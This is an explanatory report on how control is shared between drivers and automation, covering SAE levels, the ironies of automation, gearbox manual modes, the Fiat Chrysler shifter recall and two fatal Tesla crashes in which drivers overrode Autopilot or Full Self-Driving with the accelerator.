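# Failure modes of shared human-automation control, in driver assistance and beyond

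## How people and machines divide control

Shared control is any arrangement in which a person and a machine can both act on the same task. Cars, aircraft and industrial plants use it, usually because the machine does the task well most of the time and its designers rely on a person for the rest. Examples include cruise control and an airliner's autopilot. Engineers and psychologists have long puzzled over why a car that needs its driver once in many hours may be harder to make safe than one that always needs a driver or one that never does.

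A driver who steers all the time is usually already looking at the road when a hazard appears. A car that never needs a driver must deal with the hazard alone, and its makers have to build and test it for that. When the car drives and a person supervises, safety can depend on someone who has had almost nothing to do for hours and now has a few seconds to act. The safety engineer Phil Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the key to supervised driving is that the supervisor can step in effectively when needed, which he says is "easier said than done". Whether supervised driving is less safe than the other two arrangements depends on how often the machine errs and how often the person catches the error.

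### Taking turns and acting together

Under manual control, a person performs the whole task, while under full automation a machine performs all of it, including the recovery when something goes wrong, and nobody has to stand ready. Between these extremes, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) distinguished traded control from shared control in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. A person and a computer trade control when they work on the same task at different times, and share it when they work on the task at the same time.

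Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a safe gap to the car ahead, is an example of traded control. The driver hands over control of the speed by pressing a button, watches while the system works the throttle and brakes, and takes control back by braking. A steering wheel with a motor that nudges the driver towards the middle of the lane is an example of simultaneous control. The driver feels the nudge and can follow it or resist it. The steering wheel stays coupled to the road wheels, so the car's path depends on both forces at every moment. A car can combine the two arrangements, so that with both systems on, driver and machine steer together but take turns controlling the speed.

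Many researchers reserve the term "shared control" for the simultaneous kind. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) complain that even specialists apply it to any imperfect automation that involves a person, when many of these systems trade control. They require both parties to act together on a task that either could do alone under the right conditions. A collision warning doesn't qualify because the driver still does all the acting. Neither does the computer that keeps an unstable fighter jet in the air, since no pilot could do its part. They need the narrow term because they disagree among themselves about whether simultaneous or traded control suits driving better. In this report, "shared control" covers both kinds, and "simultaneous control" means only the narrower one.

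A statement that the driver "has control" may refer to the steering, to legal responsibility or to the authority to decide, and a driver can have one without the others. The engineering body SAE International strongly discourages this loose use of "control" for that reason, and instead classifies driving automation by who performs which part of the driving.

### The SAE levels

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels. The levels depend on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and reacts to it, and who must act when the system fails or reaches its limits (the fallback).

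| Level | Name (2021) | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System | System | Person, when alerted |
| 4 | High automation | System | System | System |
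| 5 | Full automation | System | System | System |

Levels 1 to 4 apply only under set conditions, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. At Level 5 the system can drive wherever and whenever a competent person could. The names "partial" and "conditional" come from the 2021 edition. The new edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026), replaced these labels with plainer descriptions. Level 2 became driver support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary".

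The most important boundary for the driver is between Levels 2 and 3. According to SAE's plain-language chart, reproduced in PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), people using systems at Level 2 and below are driving even when their feet are off the pedals and their hands are idle. From Level 3 upwards, they are not driving while the system is on. A Level 3 system might drive in slow, dense motorway traffic. When the traffic clears, it has to request a takeover, the change from machine control to human control, early enough for the person to respond. The person can also begin a takeover by starting to drive. A Level 4 system may alert the person too, but it cannot rely on a response. If the person is asleep when the motorway ends, the car must bring itself to a safe stop.

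By SAE International's definition, a Level 2 system can recognise only some of the events on the road. Unlike a Level 3 system, it does not have to detect when it has left the conditions it was built for. The driver therefore has to notice both the hazard and the system's failure to react to it.

The levels describe what the maker designed the system and the person to do, but people do not always do their part. Under SAE International's rules, a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on is still the driver, and someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still the person expected to take over. The levels are therefore useful for assigning roles but do not measure safety well, and SAE International warns against reading them as a ranking in which Level 4 is better than Level 2.

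### Who backs up whom

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. SAE International leaves it off this scale, along with systems that briefly steer a drifting car back into its lane, because they step in only for a moment and don't change the driver's job.

In a Level 2 car, the machine does the routine work and the person is the backup. Automatic emergency braking reverses these roles, so the rare, urgent part of the job falls to the machine. Unlike a person, a computer can wait a thousand hours for an emergency without its attention drifting.

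Emergency braking also gives drivers little reason to rely on it. It activates only when less than about a second remains before impact, and as Abbink remarks in the exchange with de Winter and colleagues, nobody holds the accelerator down and trusts the system to brake for them. Other protective devices do change behaviour. Ships fitted with radar in the mid-twentieth century sailed faster through busy waters, which offset part of the safety that radar had added. A backup machine can still lose some of its benefit this way, though the person at least stays in practice.

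### Terms for what goes wrong

A mode is a state of a machine that determines how it responds to a given input. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the machine is in another, such as typing a password with caps lock on. Such errors become more likely as the number of modes grows, and even more likely when the machine can change mode without a command from the user. Drivers of current cars face both conditions. Lane keeping, cruise control and emergency braking can each be on or off, and de Winter and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers had difficulty telling which were active.

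An override is a human input that replaces or suppresses the machine's command. It may or may not switch the machine off. With ordinary cruise control, pressing the accelerator makes the car go faster until the driver releases the pedal, and then the system returns to its set speed. Pressing the brake cancels the system. Both are overrides, and a driver who confuses their effects has made a mode error.

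Every override depends on a rule of arbitration, which determines whose command takes effect when the person's and the machine's conflict. Lift doors give the person priority, since they reopen if a passenger puts an arm between them as they close. Designers can also give the machine priority, or add the two inputs together, as in a steering wheel that nudges the driver.

A silent failure is a machine error that comes with no warning. For example, a freezer may stop cooling while its light still works, so the owner discovers the fault only when the food thaws. The aviation researcher Charles Billings wrote in 1991 that automation should never be allowed to fail silently, but in cars it still can. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that in two fatal crashes of Fords in this mode, neither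 the driver nor the system braked or steered before impact.

A person needs situation awareness to catch a silent failure. The psychologist Mica Endsley's standard account divides it into perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. A driver passing a row of parked cars sees that one has its front wheels turned outwards, realises that it may pull out, and gets ready to brake. Supervising a machine often weakens this awareness, but De Winter and colleagues point to experiments in which automated driving improved it, when drivers had a reason to stay attentive and used their spare capacity to look around.

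Complacency, the more common worry, means checking a machine too little because it has usually been right. In an experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues, which de Winter and colleagues describe, drivers whose automation had always worked let a hazard come closer before braking than did drivers whose automation had worked half the time or drivers who had no automation.

### The ironies of automation

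The classic explanation of why these problems belong together is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which concerns chemical plants more than vehicles. Bainbridge looked at control rooms where a computer ran the process and an operator waited for something abnormal. She argued that automation meant to remove the problem of the human operator can make it worse.

Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, which were not chosen to suit people's abilities. These tasks come down to watching the machine and taking over when it fails, without the easy, frequent work that used to surround them.

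Operators need skill to take over from automation, and that skill fades without use. Bainbridge describes how an experienced plant operator brings a process to a new setting quickly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After long enough as a monitor, the expert may perform like the novice. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual is wrong, which demands more skill than an ordinary shift. Their knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, since people acquire and retain it by using it. Bainbridge reports a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.

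The operator also needs a picture of what the process is doing now, and that takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to respond to an alarm must make decisions without that picture.

Bainbridge thought that watching the automation was the operator's least realistic duty. She cites laboratory work by Norman Mackworth showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. An alarm can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. The automation may also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, which is why she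 wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Another difficulty is that the operator has to judge whether the computer is doing the job properly, when the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator.

De Winter and colleagues found little experimental proof that automation erodes skill, largely because a proper test would have to control people's use of automation for years. Most of the evidence is correlational. For example, short-haul pilots, who land more often, flew better by hand in a simulator than long-haul pilots did, but the two groups also flew different aircraft. The best demonstration that skills fade with disuse is a 1958 laboratory study by Ammons and colleagues. People who had learned to keep a model plane level and on course did worse when they returned after one or two years, but recovered in about 15 minutes. A plant operator may have that long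 to recover, but a driver closing on a stopped car does not, so even a small and temporary loss of skill could matter on the road.

The remedies Bainbridge considered also depend on how much time there is to respond. If shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the machine should shut down automatically. If the process can run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. If a failure unfolds within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do, and where engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded that they should not build the process. Level 2 driving fits none of these cases well, because its failures can unfold in seconds but the fallback is a person. Carmakers have turned to another idea she mentions, a proposal to have a computer check where the operator is looking. Its modern form is the driver monitoring system,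 which usually uses a camera to judge whether the driver is attentive and gives a warning if not.

Automation can still help when it relieves people of real work. Bainbridge reports experiments in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy simulated cockpit. Her concern was operators with too little to do. It led her to describe as perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may require the greatest investment in operator training. Airlines can make that investment, with selected crews, simulators and strict procedures, but the buyer of a partly automated car may get little more than an owner's manual.

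## Automatic gearboxes with a manual override

Most cars with an automatic gearbox also let the driver choose a gear by hand. The gearbox's computer decides which of the driver's requests to carry out.

A low gear gives the wheels more force but makes the engine turn faster at any given road speed. A high gear lets the engine turn more slowly, which saves fuel. When the driver lifts off the accelerator in a low gear, the engine holds the car back. This is called engine braking, and it reduces the load on the brakes on a long descent.

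### How the gearbox picks a gear

The computer in an automatic gearbox follows a shift schedule, which sets the road speeds at which it changes gear. According to Hebbale, Kim and colleagues (2008), in *Smart Shift Adaptive Schedule for Automatic Transmissions*, most gearboxes of the time used a single schedule based on road speed and throttle position, which is roughly how far the driver has pressed the accelerator. The workshop manual for one four-speed gearbox, ManualsLib's *Automatic Transaxle*, gives these speeds in km/h:

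| Gear change | Throttle closed | Throttle fully open |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 12 | 49 |
| 2nd to 3rd | 27 | 97 |
| 3rd to 4th | 45 | 154 |
| 4th to 3rd | 30 | 139 |
| 3rd to 2nd | 19 | 78 |
| 2nd to 1st | 10 | 40 |

A car coasting at 60 km/h is in fourth gear. If the driver floors the accelerator to overtake, the right-hand column applies. The car is below the speeds for dropping to third (139 km/h) and second (78 km/h), but above the speed for dropping to first (40 km/h), so the gearbox shifts down to second, which drivers call kickdown, and stays there until the car reaches 97 km/h.

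The car shifts up into fourth gear at one speed and back down to third at a lower one. Without that gap, a car travelling at a steady 45 km/h could switch repeatedly between the two gears. The software company MathWorks includes a similar guard against rapid switching in its model of a gearbox controller.

A schedule of this kind does not adjust for a heavy trailer or a steep hill. Hebbale and colleagues proposed estimating the load by comparing the car's acceleration with that of a lightly loaded car on a flat road. Some newer gearboxes also respond to driving conditions and shift down by themselves on a descent. But a driver can see a hill ahead and choose a lower gear before reaching it.

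### What the driver can and cannot command

In manual mode, the driver requests a higher or lower gear by tapping the gear lever or a steering-wheel paddle. The computer still carries out the shift and can block it. Owners' manuals give the rules for when the driver or the computer decides, and these rules differ between makes. The table compares the rules in Mazda's *Automatic Transaxle*, Toyota's *Automatic transmission* and Kia's *Manual mode*.

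| | Mazda | Toyota | Kia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the driver selects | A gear | The highest gear allowed | A gear |
| What the gearbox refuses | Upshifts at too low a speed and downshifts at too high a speed | Some downshifts | Some shifts, to protect performance and safety |
| How it signals a refusal | For downshifts, the gear number flashes twice | A buzzer sounds twice | Not specified |
| When it shifts anyway | Down as the car slows, or when the driver floors the accelerator | Up, to keep the engine from overrevving | Down as the car slows, and up when the engine turns too fast |

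All three gearboxes therefore let the driver choose only within limits. Mazda and Toyota also protect the gearbox from heat. If the fluid gets too hot, the Mazda may return to automatic mode and the selected gear number goes out. Manual mode comes back when the fluid cools, so the car can change mode twice without the driver commanding it.

Some of these rules depend on settings that seem to have little to do with gears. Mazda's *Automatic Transmission* describes a sports car in which flooring the accelerator in manual mode returns the gearbox to automatic, unless the driver has switched off stability control, which helps to prevent skids. Similarly, according to its manual, the 2018 BMW X5's sport gearbox does not shift up by itself at the engine's limit if stability control is off or the car is in its sportiest setting. A driver who relies on the gearbox to protect the engine may lose that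 protection by pressing a button for something else.

### Mistakes that neither a manual nor a plain automatic allows

In a car with a clutch pedal, the driver knows that nobody else will change gear, and in a plain automatic left in D, the gearbox always does it. With a manual mode added, the driver can leave the shifting to the gearbox while the gearbox waits for the driver's command.

Drivers can shift into manual mode by accident because its slot often sits right beside D. Mazda warns that this can happen even to people who never mean to use manual mode, and that the car may then stay in an unsuitable gear as it speeds up. It tells them to check the mode if they hear the engine racing. A reader's comment under Autotrader's *Automatic Transmission with Manual Mode Explained* describes such a case. The commenter had owned a Hyundai for two weeks and did not know it had a manual mode. After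 knocking the lever into it while selecting D, the commenter drove at 30 to 40 mph in first gear, with a loud grinding noise and a burning smell from the vents, and learned the cause only later from the owner's manual.

This mode error is unusual because the mistake is an omission. The driver sets off without touching the lever again, which is right in D but wrong in manual mode. The gearbox's protections may not end the mistake quickly. It shifts up automatically only when the engine nears its limit. Flooring the accelerator would return the Mazda sports car to automatic, but a driver alarmed by the noise is unlikely to do that.

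The number on the display can also mislead drivers. In most manual modes, as Autotrader explains, "3" makes the gearbox hold third gear for as long as possible. On an older automatic with the positions D-3-2-1, "3" sets the highest gear allowed, so the gearbox can still use first and second. Toyota's manual mode works the same way as these older automatics, even though the driver taps a lever to change the number. So did Jaguar's J-shaped lever gate, which The Autopian's *Early ‘Manumatic’ Transmissions Were Even Weirder Than You Remember* criticises for letting drivers select only a range of gears when they wanted a specific one.

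The difference matters on snow, where starting in second gear sends less force to the wheels, so they are less likely to spin. Mazda provides a setting that holds second for this purpose, but a driver who selects "2" in the old Jaguar may still pull away in first.

Carmakers also disagree about what pushing the lever forward should do. It selects a lower gear in BMWs and Mazdas but a higher one in Kias, and The Drive's *Why ‘Backwards’ Sequential Shifters Make More Sense to More People* reports that Audi, Volkswagen and nearly all Toyotas work the same way as Kias. Racing drivers prefer to push forward for a lower gear because they change down while braking, when their bodies are already moving forward. The other layout may suit people who change down to slow the car, since pulling the lever back is like pulling on a horse's reins. An Audi spokesperson told The Drive that the company had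 always done it that way and that drivers had got used to it.

Either direction can work for someone who drives only one car, but the difference becomes a problem when a person changes cars. Kia advises drivers on slippery roads to push the lever forward, which selects a higher gear. In a Mazda, the driver pushes forward to select a lower gear, and Mazda warns that changing down on a wet or icy road can make the tyres skid. The gearbox will not shift down if the car is going too fast for the lower gear, but that check depends on speed, and a shift that is harmless on dry tarmac could still cause a skid on ice.

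### The Fiat Chrysler lever

In the best-documented case of trouble with a gear lever, drivers of some Fiat Chrysler cars meant to select Park and got another position instead. The problem was in selecting Park, Reverse, Neutral or Drive, not in manual shifting. It is relevant here because moving the lever only sent a request, which a computer could reject.

A conventional lever stays where the driver puts it, so its position shows which gear the car is in. The Fiat Chrysler lever looked conventional but sprang back to the centre after every movement. It sent the driver's request to the gearbox's computer, and the selected position lit up on the lever and the dashboard. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tested the lever and found it unintuitive, with poor tactile and visual feedback. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), the report on the first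 stage of its investigation, lists injuries, including three fractured pelvises, to people whose cars rolled away.

According to the company's reply to the regulator (FCA US, 2015), if the driver requested Park above 1.2 mph, the computer put the car in Neutral instead, because engaging Park in a moving car can damage the drivetrain. It also sounded a chime and displayed a message that the speed was too high. The driver then had to slow down and move the lever again.

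Another safeguard prevented the engine stop button from switching off the engine below 5 mph unless the car was in Park. It was meant to remind drivers to select Park before getting out, and to keep the car from rolling away with its engine off.

Together these safeguards could mislead a driver in a hurry. Suppose the driver moves the lever towards Park while the car is still rolling at 2 mph. The car goes into Neutral, and the lever springs back to the centre, as it would after a successful shift. The driver presses the button to stop the engine, but it keeps running, so quietly that the driver doesn't notice. A chime sounds as the door opens. If the driver ignores it and gets out, the car can roll away.

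NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), which closed the second stage of the investigation (EA16-002), confirms that some drivers believed they had selected Park and then switched off the engine, when they had done neither. Others had left the engine running on purpose, so the rule about the stop button could not help them. If the car was in Reverse with its parking sensors on, the sensor display took priority over the warning that the car was not in Park.

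The investigation led to recall 16V-240, which covered about 811,586 vehicles: Dodge Chargers and Chrysler 300s from model years 2012 to 2014 and Jeep Grand Cherokees from 2014 and 2015. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 686 complaints, 266 crashes and 68 incidents with injuries. That is about one reported crash for every 3,000 vehicles. The count included no deaths, but the agency noted a fatal incident in California in June 2016 that might have been related.

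NHTSA wrote that the lever appeared to violate several basic design rules:

- Controls should be consistent.
- Controls and displays should work the way people expect.
- The user should have to remember as little as possible.
- The most frequent operations, and those that matter most for safety, should be the easiest.

Fiat Chrysler denied that the cars were defective. FCA US said that the displays always showed the correct gear and that every lever it inspected worked as designed, and it blamed drivers who got out without checking the display or setting the parking brake. It added that 87% of the reports it had received described only dissatisfaction with the lever and involved no crash, injury or damage. But many of those owners complained that they could not reliably get the gear they wanted without looking at a display, which is what NHTSA's testing had found. According to the company's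 later chronology, FCA US (2018), neither side found a mechanical or electronic fault. They disagreed about whether a control that works as designed can still be unsafe because people predictably misuse it. The company had already begun replacing the lever with one that stays in the selected position. NHTSA's field data support that decision, since they showed higher error rates and more rollaways with the old design.

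For cars already on the road, the remedy was new software called Auto Park. It covers three situations:

| Situation | Original response | With Auto Park, at 1.2 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| The driver presses the engine button without being in Park | The engine keeps running | The car shifts to Park and the engine stops |
| The driver gets out with the engine running and the car not in Park | A chime and, in most cases, a message | The car shifts to Park if the seat belt is undone, the door is open and the brake is released |
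| The driver asks for Park while moving too fast | The car shifts to Neutral, and the driver must ask again | The car shifts to Park if it slows enough within five seconds |

The original software rejected an unsafe request and left the driver to notice, whereas Auto Park completes the action that the driver almost certainly intended. The five-second rule revives an idea from the four-speed gearbox described earlier. When a driver moved the lever to "L" (low) at more than 49 km/h, that gearbox shifted to second gear, then to first once the car had slowed down, without the driver having to repeat the request.

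Cars can roll away for reasons other than a faulty gear selector, so complaints alone do not prove that the selector is at fault. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) covers a later investigation of 1,280,728 Ram pickups and Dodge Durangos, in which owners also reported rollaways after shifting to Park. In its closing text, reprinted in *Vehicle Rollaway*, the agency attributes incidents in repaired vehicles to causes such as slippery surfaces and mechanical failures, and reports rates similar to those in other vehicles. It found no defect that called for further action.

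### One stalk for gears and cruise control

Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, surveyed its members about the gear selectors in 19,000 vehicles from model years 2017 to 2020. The brands with the lowest satisfaction used unconventional designs, such as buttons and spring-return levers. Owners of luxury brands were more likely to select the wrong gear, or to confuse the selector with another control. The survey did not count crashes, so it cannot show how dangerous these mistakes were.

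The gear selector is especially easy to confuse with another control in Rivian's electric vehicles, where a single stalk to the right of the steering wheel selects the gear and operates adaptive cruise control. Pushing the stalk up cancels cruise control if it is on, but can select Neutral or Reverse if it is off. According to Carscoops' *Modern Gear Shifters Are Too Confusing, Leave Drivers Frustrated, Stranded, Or Worse*, testers accidentally shifted a Rivian R1S into Reverse while trying to turn off adaptive cruise control.

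Two editors from the car site Edmunds had a similar scare when the Rivian R1T pickup they were in lost power on a motorway. Edmunds' *Rivian Releases R1T Update to Prevent Unintended Shifts* explains that the driver switched on cruise control, cancelled it with the brake and then bumped the stalk upwards for 0.2 seconds, all in less than a minute. The bump was long enough to select Neutral. A software update now makes the vehicle wait before accepting Neutral or Reverse when cruise control has just ended, a delay Edmunds measured at about three seconds. It also adds a chime when the driver-assistance system switches off.

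The delay addresses the moment when a driver is most likely to misjudge what the stalk will do. The same stalk still controls both functions. InsideEVs reports that Rivian's chief executive, RJ Scaringe, has said the company's next models will keep a stalk for selecting gears.

### Why a wrong gear is usually harmless

Choosing the wrong forward gear is much less serious than selecting Reverse or Neutral. The car keeps going in the same direction, and the steering and brakes work as before. Too high a gear makes the car sluggish, while too low a gear makes the engine loud and slows the car more when the driver lifts off the accelerator. On a slippery road this extra slowing can cause a skid, but elsewhere the driver usually has time to correct the mistake.

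The driver is also likely to notice a gearbox stuck in first, because the engine gets louder as the car speeds up and the driver is still in the car, steering and watching the road. This comes close to the obvious failure that Bainbridge wanted from automation. The driver of a Fiat Chrysler car in Neutral was about to walk away and had no such clue, because the engine was quiet.

Refusals also protect the machine. If a driver requests first gear at motorway speed, the car stays in a higher gear and the driver hears a buzzer or sees a flashing number. Refusing a downshift does little harm because the brakes still work, whereas a driver who was refused Park could step out of a car that was free to roll.

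## Pressing the accelerator while the car is driving: Key Largo 2019 and Katy 2026

Unlike the gearboxes described above, which can block a driver's request, driver-assistance systems usually respond to the accelerator, even when the driver presses it to exceed the speed the system has set. In two fatal Tesla crashes, in Florida in 2019 and Texas in 2026, the driver was overriding the car in this way.

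### What the pedal switches off

Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Pressing the brake normally cancels both.

Pressing the accelerator has a narrower effect. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling in the Florida crash case, describes how it worked in a 2019 Model S. The driver overrode cruise control only while pressing the pedal, as with ordinary cruise control, and Autosteer stayed on. After six seconds, a dashboard message warned that cruise control would not brake.

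The driver feels the car speed up while the wheel keeps making its own corrections. Apart from the message, little suggests that the car has stopped braking for traffic. The car is steering and the driver is controlling the speed, as in Level 1 automation. A driver who still expects the car to slow down for obstacles, as it did a minute earlier, is making a mode error. This error doesn't arise in manual driving, where the driver wouldn't expect the car to slow for traffic, or in a driverless car, where the passenger has no pedal to press.

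The rule still has a sensible purpose. Drivers press the accelerator to overtake, to join a motorway, or because cruise control has slowed down unnecessarily. If every press also switched off the automatic steering, the car would stop keeping its lane just as it gained speed, and a driver who had not noticed could drift off the road.

### Key Largo, April 2019

George McGee made a 100-mile trip from Boca Raton to the Key Largo area two or three times a week. According to his car's records, Autopilot was on for 84% to 91% of his driving time. On the night of April 25, 2019, he was using Autopilot on Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane road with very little lighting. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him turn it on there and capped the speed at 45 mph.

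McGee pressed the accelerator, never beyond 20% of its travel, and took the car to about 62 mph. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on the phone to an airline when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it.

The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. A driver looking ahead could have seen it clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound a warning for any of them. Autopilot kept steering until 1.65 seconds before impact, when it shut off with a visual alert. By then the car was about 45 metres away, too close for a driver to react and stop.

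The Tesla crossed the junction and hit the side of the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later testified that he knew it was his job, not the car's, to react to stop signs, but he also said he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. The car displayed only one message that cruise control would not brake, 66 seconds before the crash, and the court's account records no further alert until Autopilot shut off. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) counted four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds and one audible warning, which told McGee to put his hands on the wheel.

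It is less clear that the pedal explains why the car failed to brake. Pressing it disabled cruise control's ordinary braking, but the two sides disputed whether it also disabled automatic emergency braking. Tesla argued that emergency braking would not have reacted anyway, because in 2019 such systems responded only to the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane. The software that detected the Tahoe was running in what Tesla calls shadow mode, in which it collects data for future features and cannot brake or steer. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, partly agreed. He attributed the lack of braking to factors such as the lighting, the speed and the angle of the Tahoe, and he never firmly concluded that emergency braking should have activated.

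So the car might have hit the Tahoe even if McGee's foot had been off the accelerator, but it would probably have been going slower. At the 45 mph cap, it would have had about half as much kinetic energy as at 62 mph and would have taken about 15 seconds instead of 11 to cover the last 1,000 feet.

### The verdict and the appeal

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial. In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%, which made Tesla's share of the compensation about $42 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter misconduct rather than compensate for harm, bringing the total against Tesla to about $243 million.

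Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). She also held that the owner's manual warnings were more like instructions, according to CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (case number 26-10858, according to Electrek). Business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. One brief, on the Washington Legal Foundation's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) page, is a request to reverse the punitive damages. The foundation still listed the case as in litigation in August. The punitive award may be more vulnerable than the rest of the verdict. In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive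 damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, partly because the system met the industry standards of its time and Tesla had warned drivers against misusing it. Tesla argues that federal judges applying Florida law have to follow that decision. Even if Tesla wins on this point, the finding that it was 33% at fault could stand.

### Katy, June 2026

In the Texas crash, the system was newer and the driver pressed the accelerator much harder. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on July 15, gives the basic facts. At about 8:03 p.m. on June 19, a 44-year-old man was driving a 2025 Tesla Model 3 along Rose Hollow Lane in Katy, a residential street with a 30 mph limit. It was still light, and the road was dry. The street ends at a junction where drivers have to turn right. The car went straight on, left the road and crashed into a house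 at more than 70 mph, killing Martha Avila, aged 76, who was inside. The driver had minor injuries.

Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. He was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla classes as Level 2 despite its name. The car's data showed that he had engaged it and that, before the crash, he "manually overrode" it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. This is consistent with his statement, because the NTSB does not report that he had switched the system off, and a driver who overrides it with the accelerator may reasonably believe it is still on.

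Tesla had given a similar account within days. Its head of artificial intelligence, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that the car was going 73 mph in the crash and that the accelerator was still pressed afterwards (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). At that speed, a car has almost six times as much kinetic energy as at the street's speed limit. According to the police report, the driver was not drunk and was cooperating. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on July 1, according to the local news site Covering Katy.

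The pedal data make it unlikely that the software sped up by itself and drove into the house, and Fortune took them to suggest that the software was not to blame. But the data cover only the pedal, and the preliminary report does not explain why the driver pressed it, how fast the car was going at that moment or what the software had been doing until then. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause and says every aspect of the crash is under investigation. NHTSA has opened its own investigation.

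A driver who means to brake can hit the accelerator by mistake. The car surges forward, and the driver, believing their foot is on the brake, pushes harder. This mistake could explain why a driver held the accelerator down even after the impact, but so could a medical emergency or a deliberate act.

If the Katy driver pressed the accelerator by mistake, the automation could have contributed even if it didn't command the acceleration. People driving manually usually have a foot on or just above a pedal and know which one it is. When the car controls its own speed, the driver's foot may be resting on the floor, and a driver startled by something the car does has to find the brake quickly. Investigators would need to know what happened in the seconds before the driver pressed the pedal to tell whether something like this happened in Katy.

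### Did the driver take charge?

Tesla's defense over Key Largo is that a driver who overrides the system takes control and is responsible for the result. The company argued that no car would have stopped while its driver was "telling it to 'go'". It pointed out that under industry guidance for Level 2, the driver decides when to use the system and when to override it. Its tests of the top-rated cars of 2019 found none that would have avoided the crash at McGee's speed. McGee accepted that he would have stopped if he had been watching the road.

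Much of this is persuasive. A Level 2 driver's job is to back up the software, which the driver couldn't do effectively if the car could overrule them whenever its software disagreed. But Tesla infers too much from McGee's use of the pedal. Pressing it a fifth of the way showed that he wanted to go faster than 45 mph, but not that he had seen the junction or wanted to drive through it. Autopilot was also still steering for him while he pressed it.

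The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's design had encouraged McGee to stop paying attention. Autopilot monitored attention mainly through a sensor that detected whether the driver's hands were slightly turning the steering wheel. A driver who ignored three warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until the driver shifted into Park and back into Drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, and typically restarted Autopilot after about two and a half minutes. On the night of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another.

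The check also couldn't detect whether the driver was watching the road. In its defence, Tesla stressed that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds, and treated this as proof that he was in control. But for part of that time he was looking at the floor. A camera pointed at his face might have detected this. By Tesla's count, only four cars on the market had one in 2019.

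The plaintiffs also faulted Tesla for allowing Autopilot on Card Sound Road. The car could identify the type of road from its position, and used this to cap the speed. Tesla replied that only one car in 2019, a Cadillac designed for hands-free driving, restricted its system to approved roads. It added that Autopilot followed lane markings and did not depend on maps. Following lane markings explains why Autopilot could work on such a road, but does not show that it was safe to use there.

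NHTSA later investigated whether Autopilot weakened drivers' supervision. It concluded, in findings that the court quotes, that the system combined "weak usage controls" with "high control authority". The car did much of the driving but did little to make sure that anyone was watching, and drivers can become complacent under those conditions. Tesla points out that NHTSA reached this conclusion five years after the crash, but the NTSB had already responded to a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016 by recommending better monitoring and limits on where such systems work.

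Whether a different design would have saved Benavides Leon is harder to establish. Moore believed that a week-long ban after each strikeout would have made McGee drive more carefully, and Tesla has since introduced such a policy. But Moore based his opinion partly on informal conversations with Tesla owners. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other expert, conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. Drivers without Autopilot have also run that stop sign. The judge let the jury weigh most of this testimony because an expert's opinion must be reliable but doesn't have to be certain.

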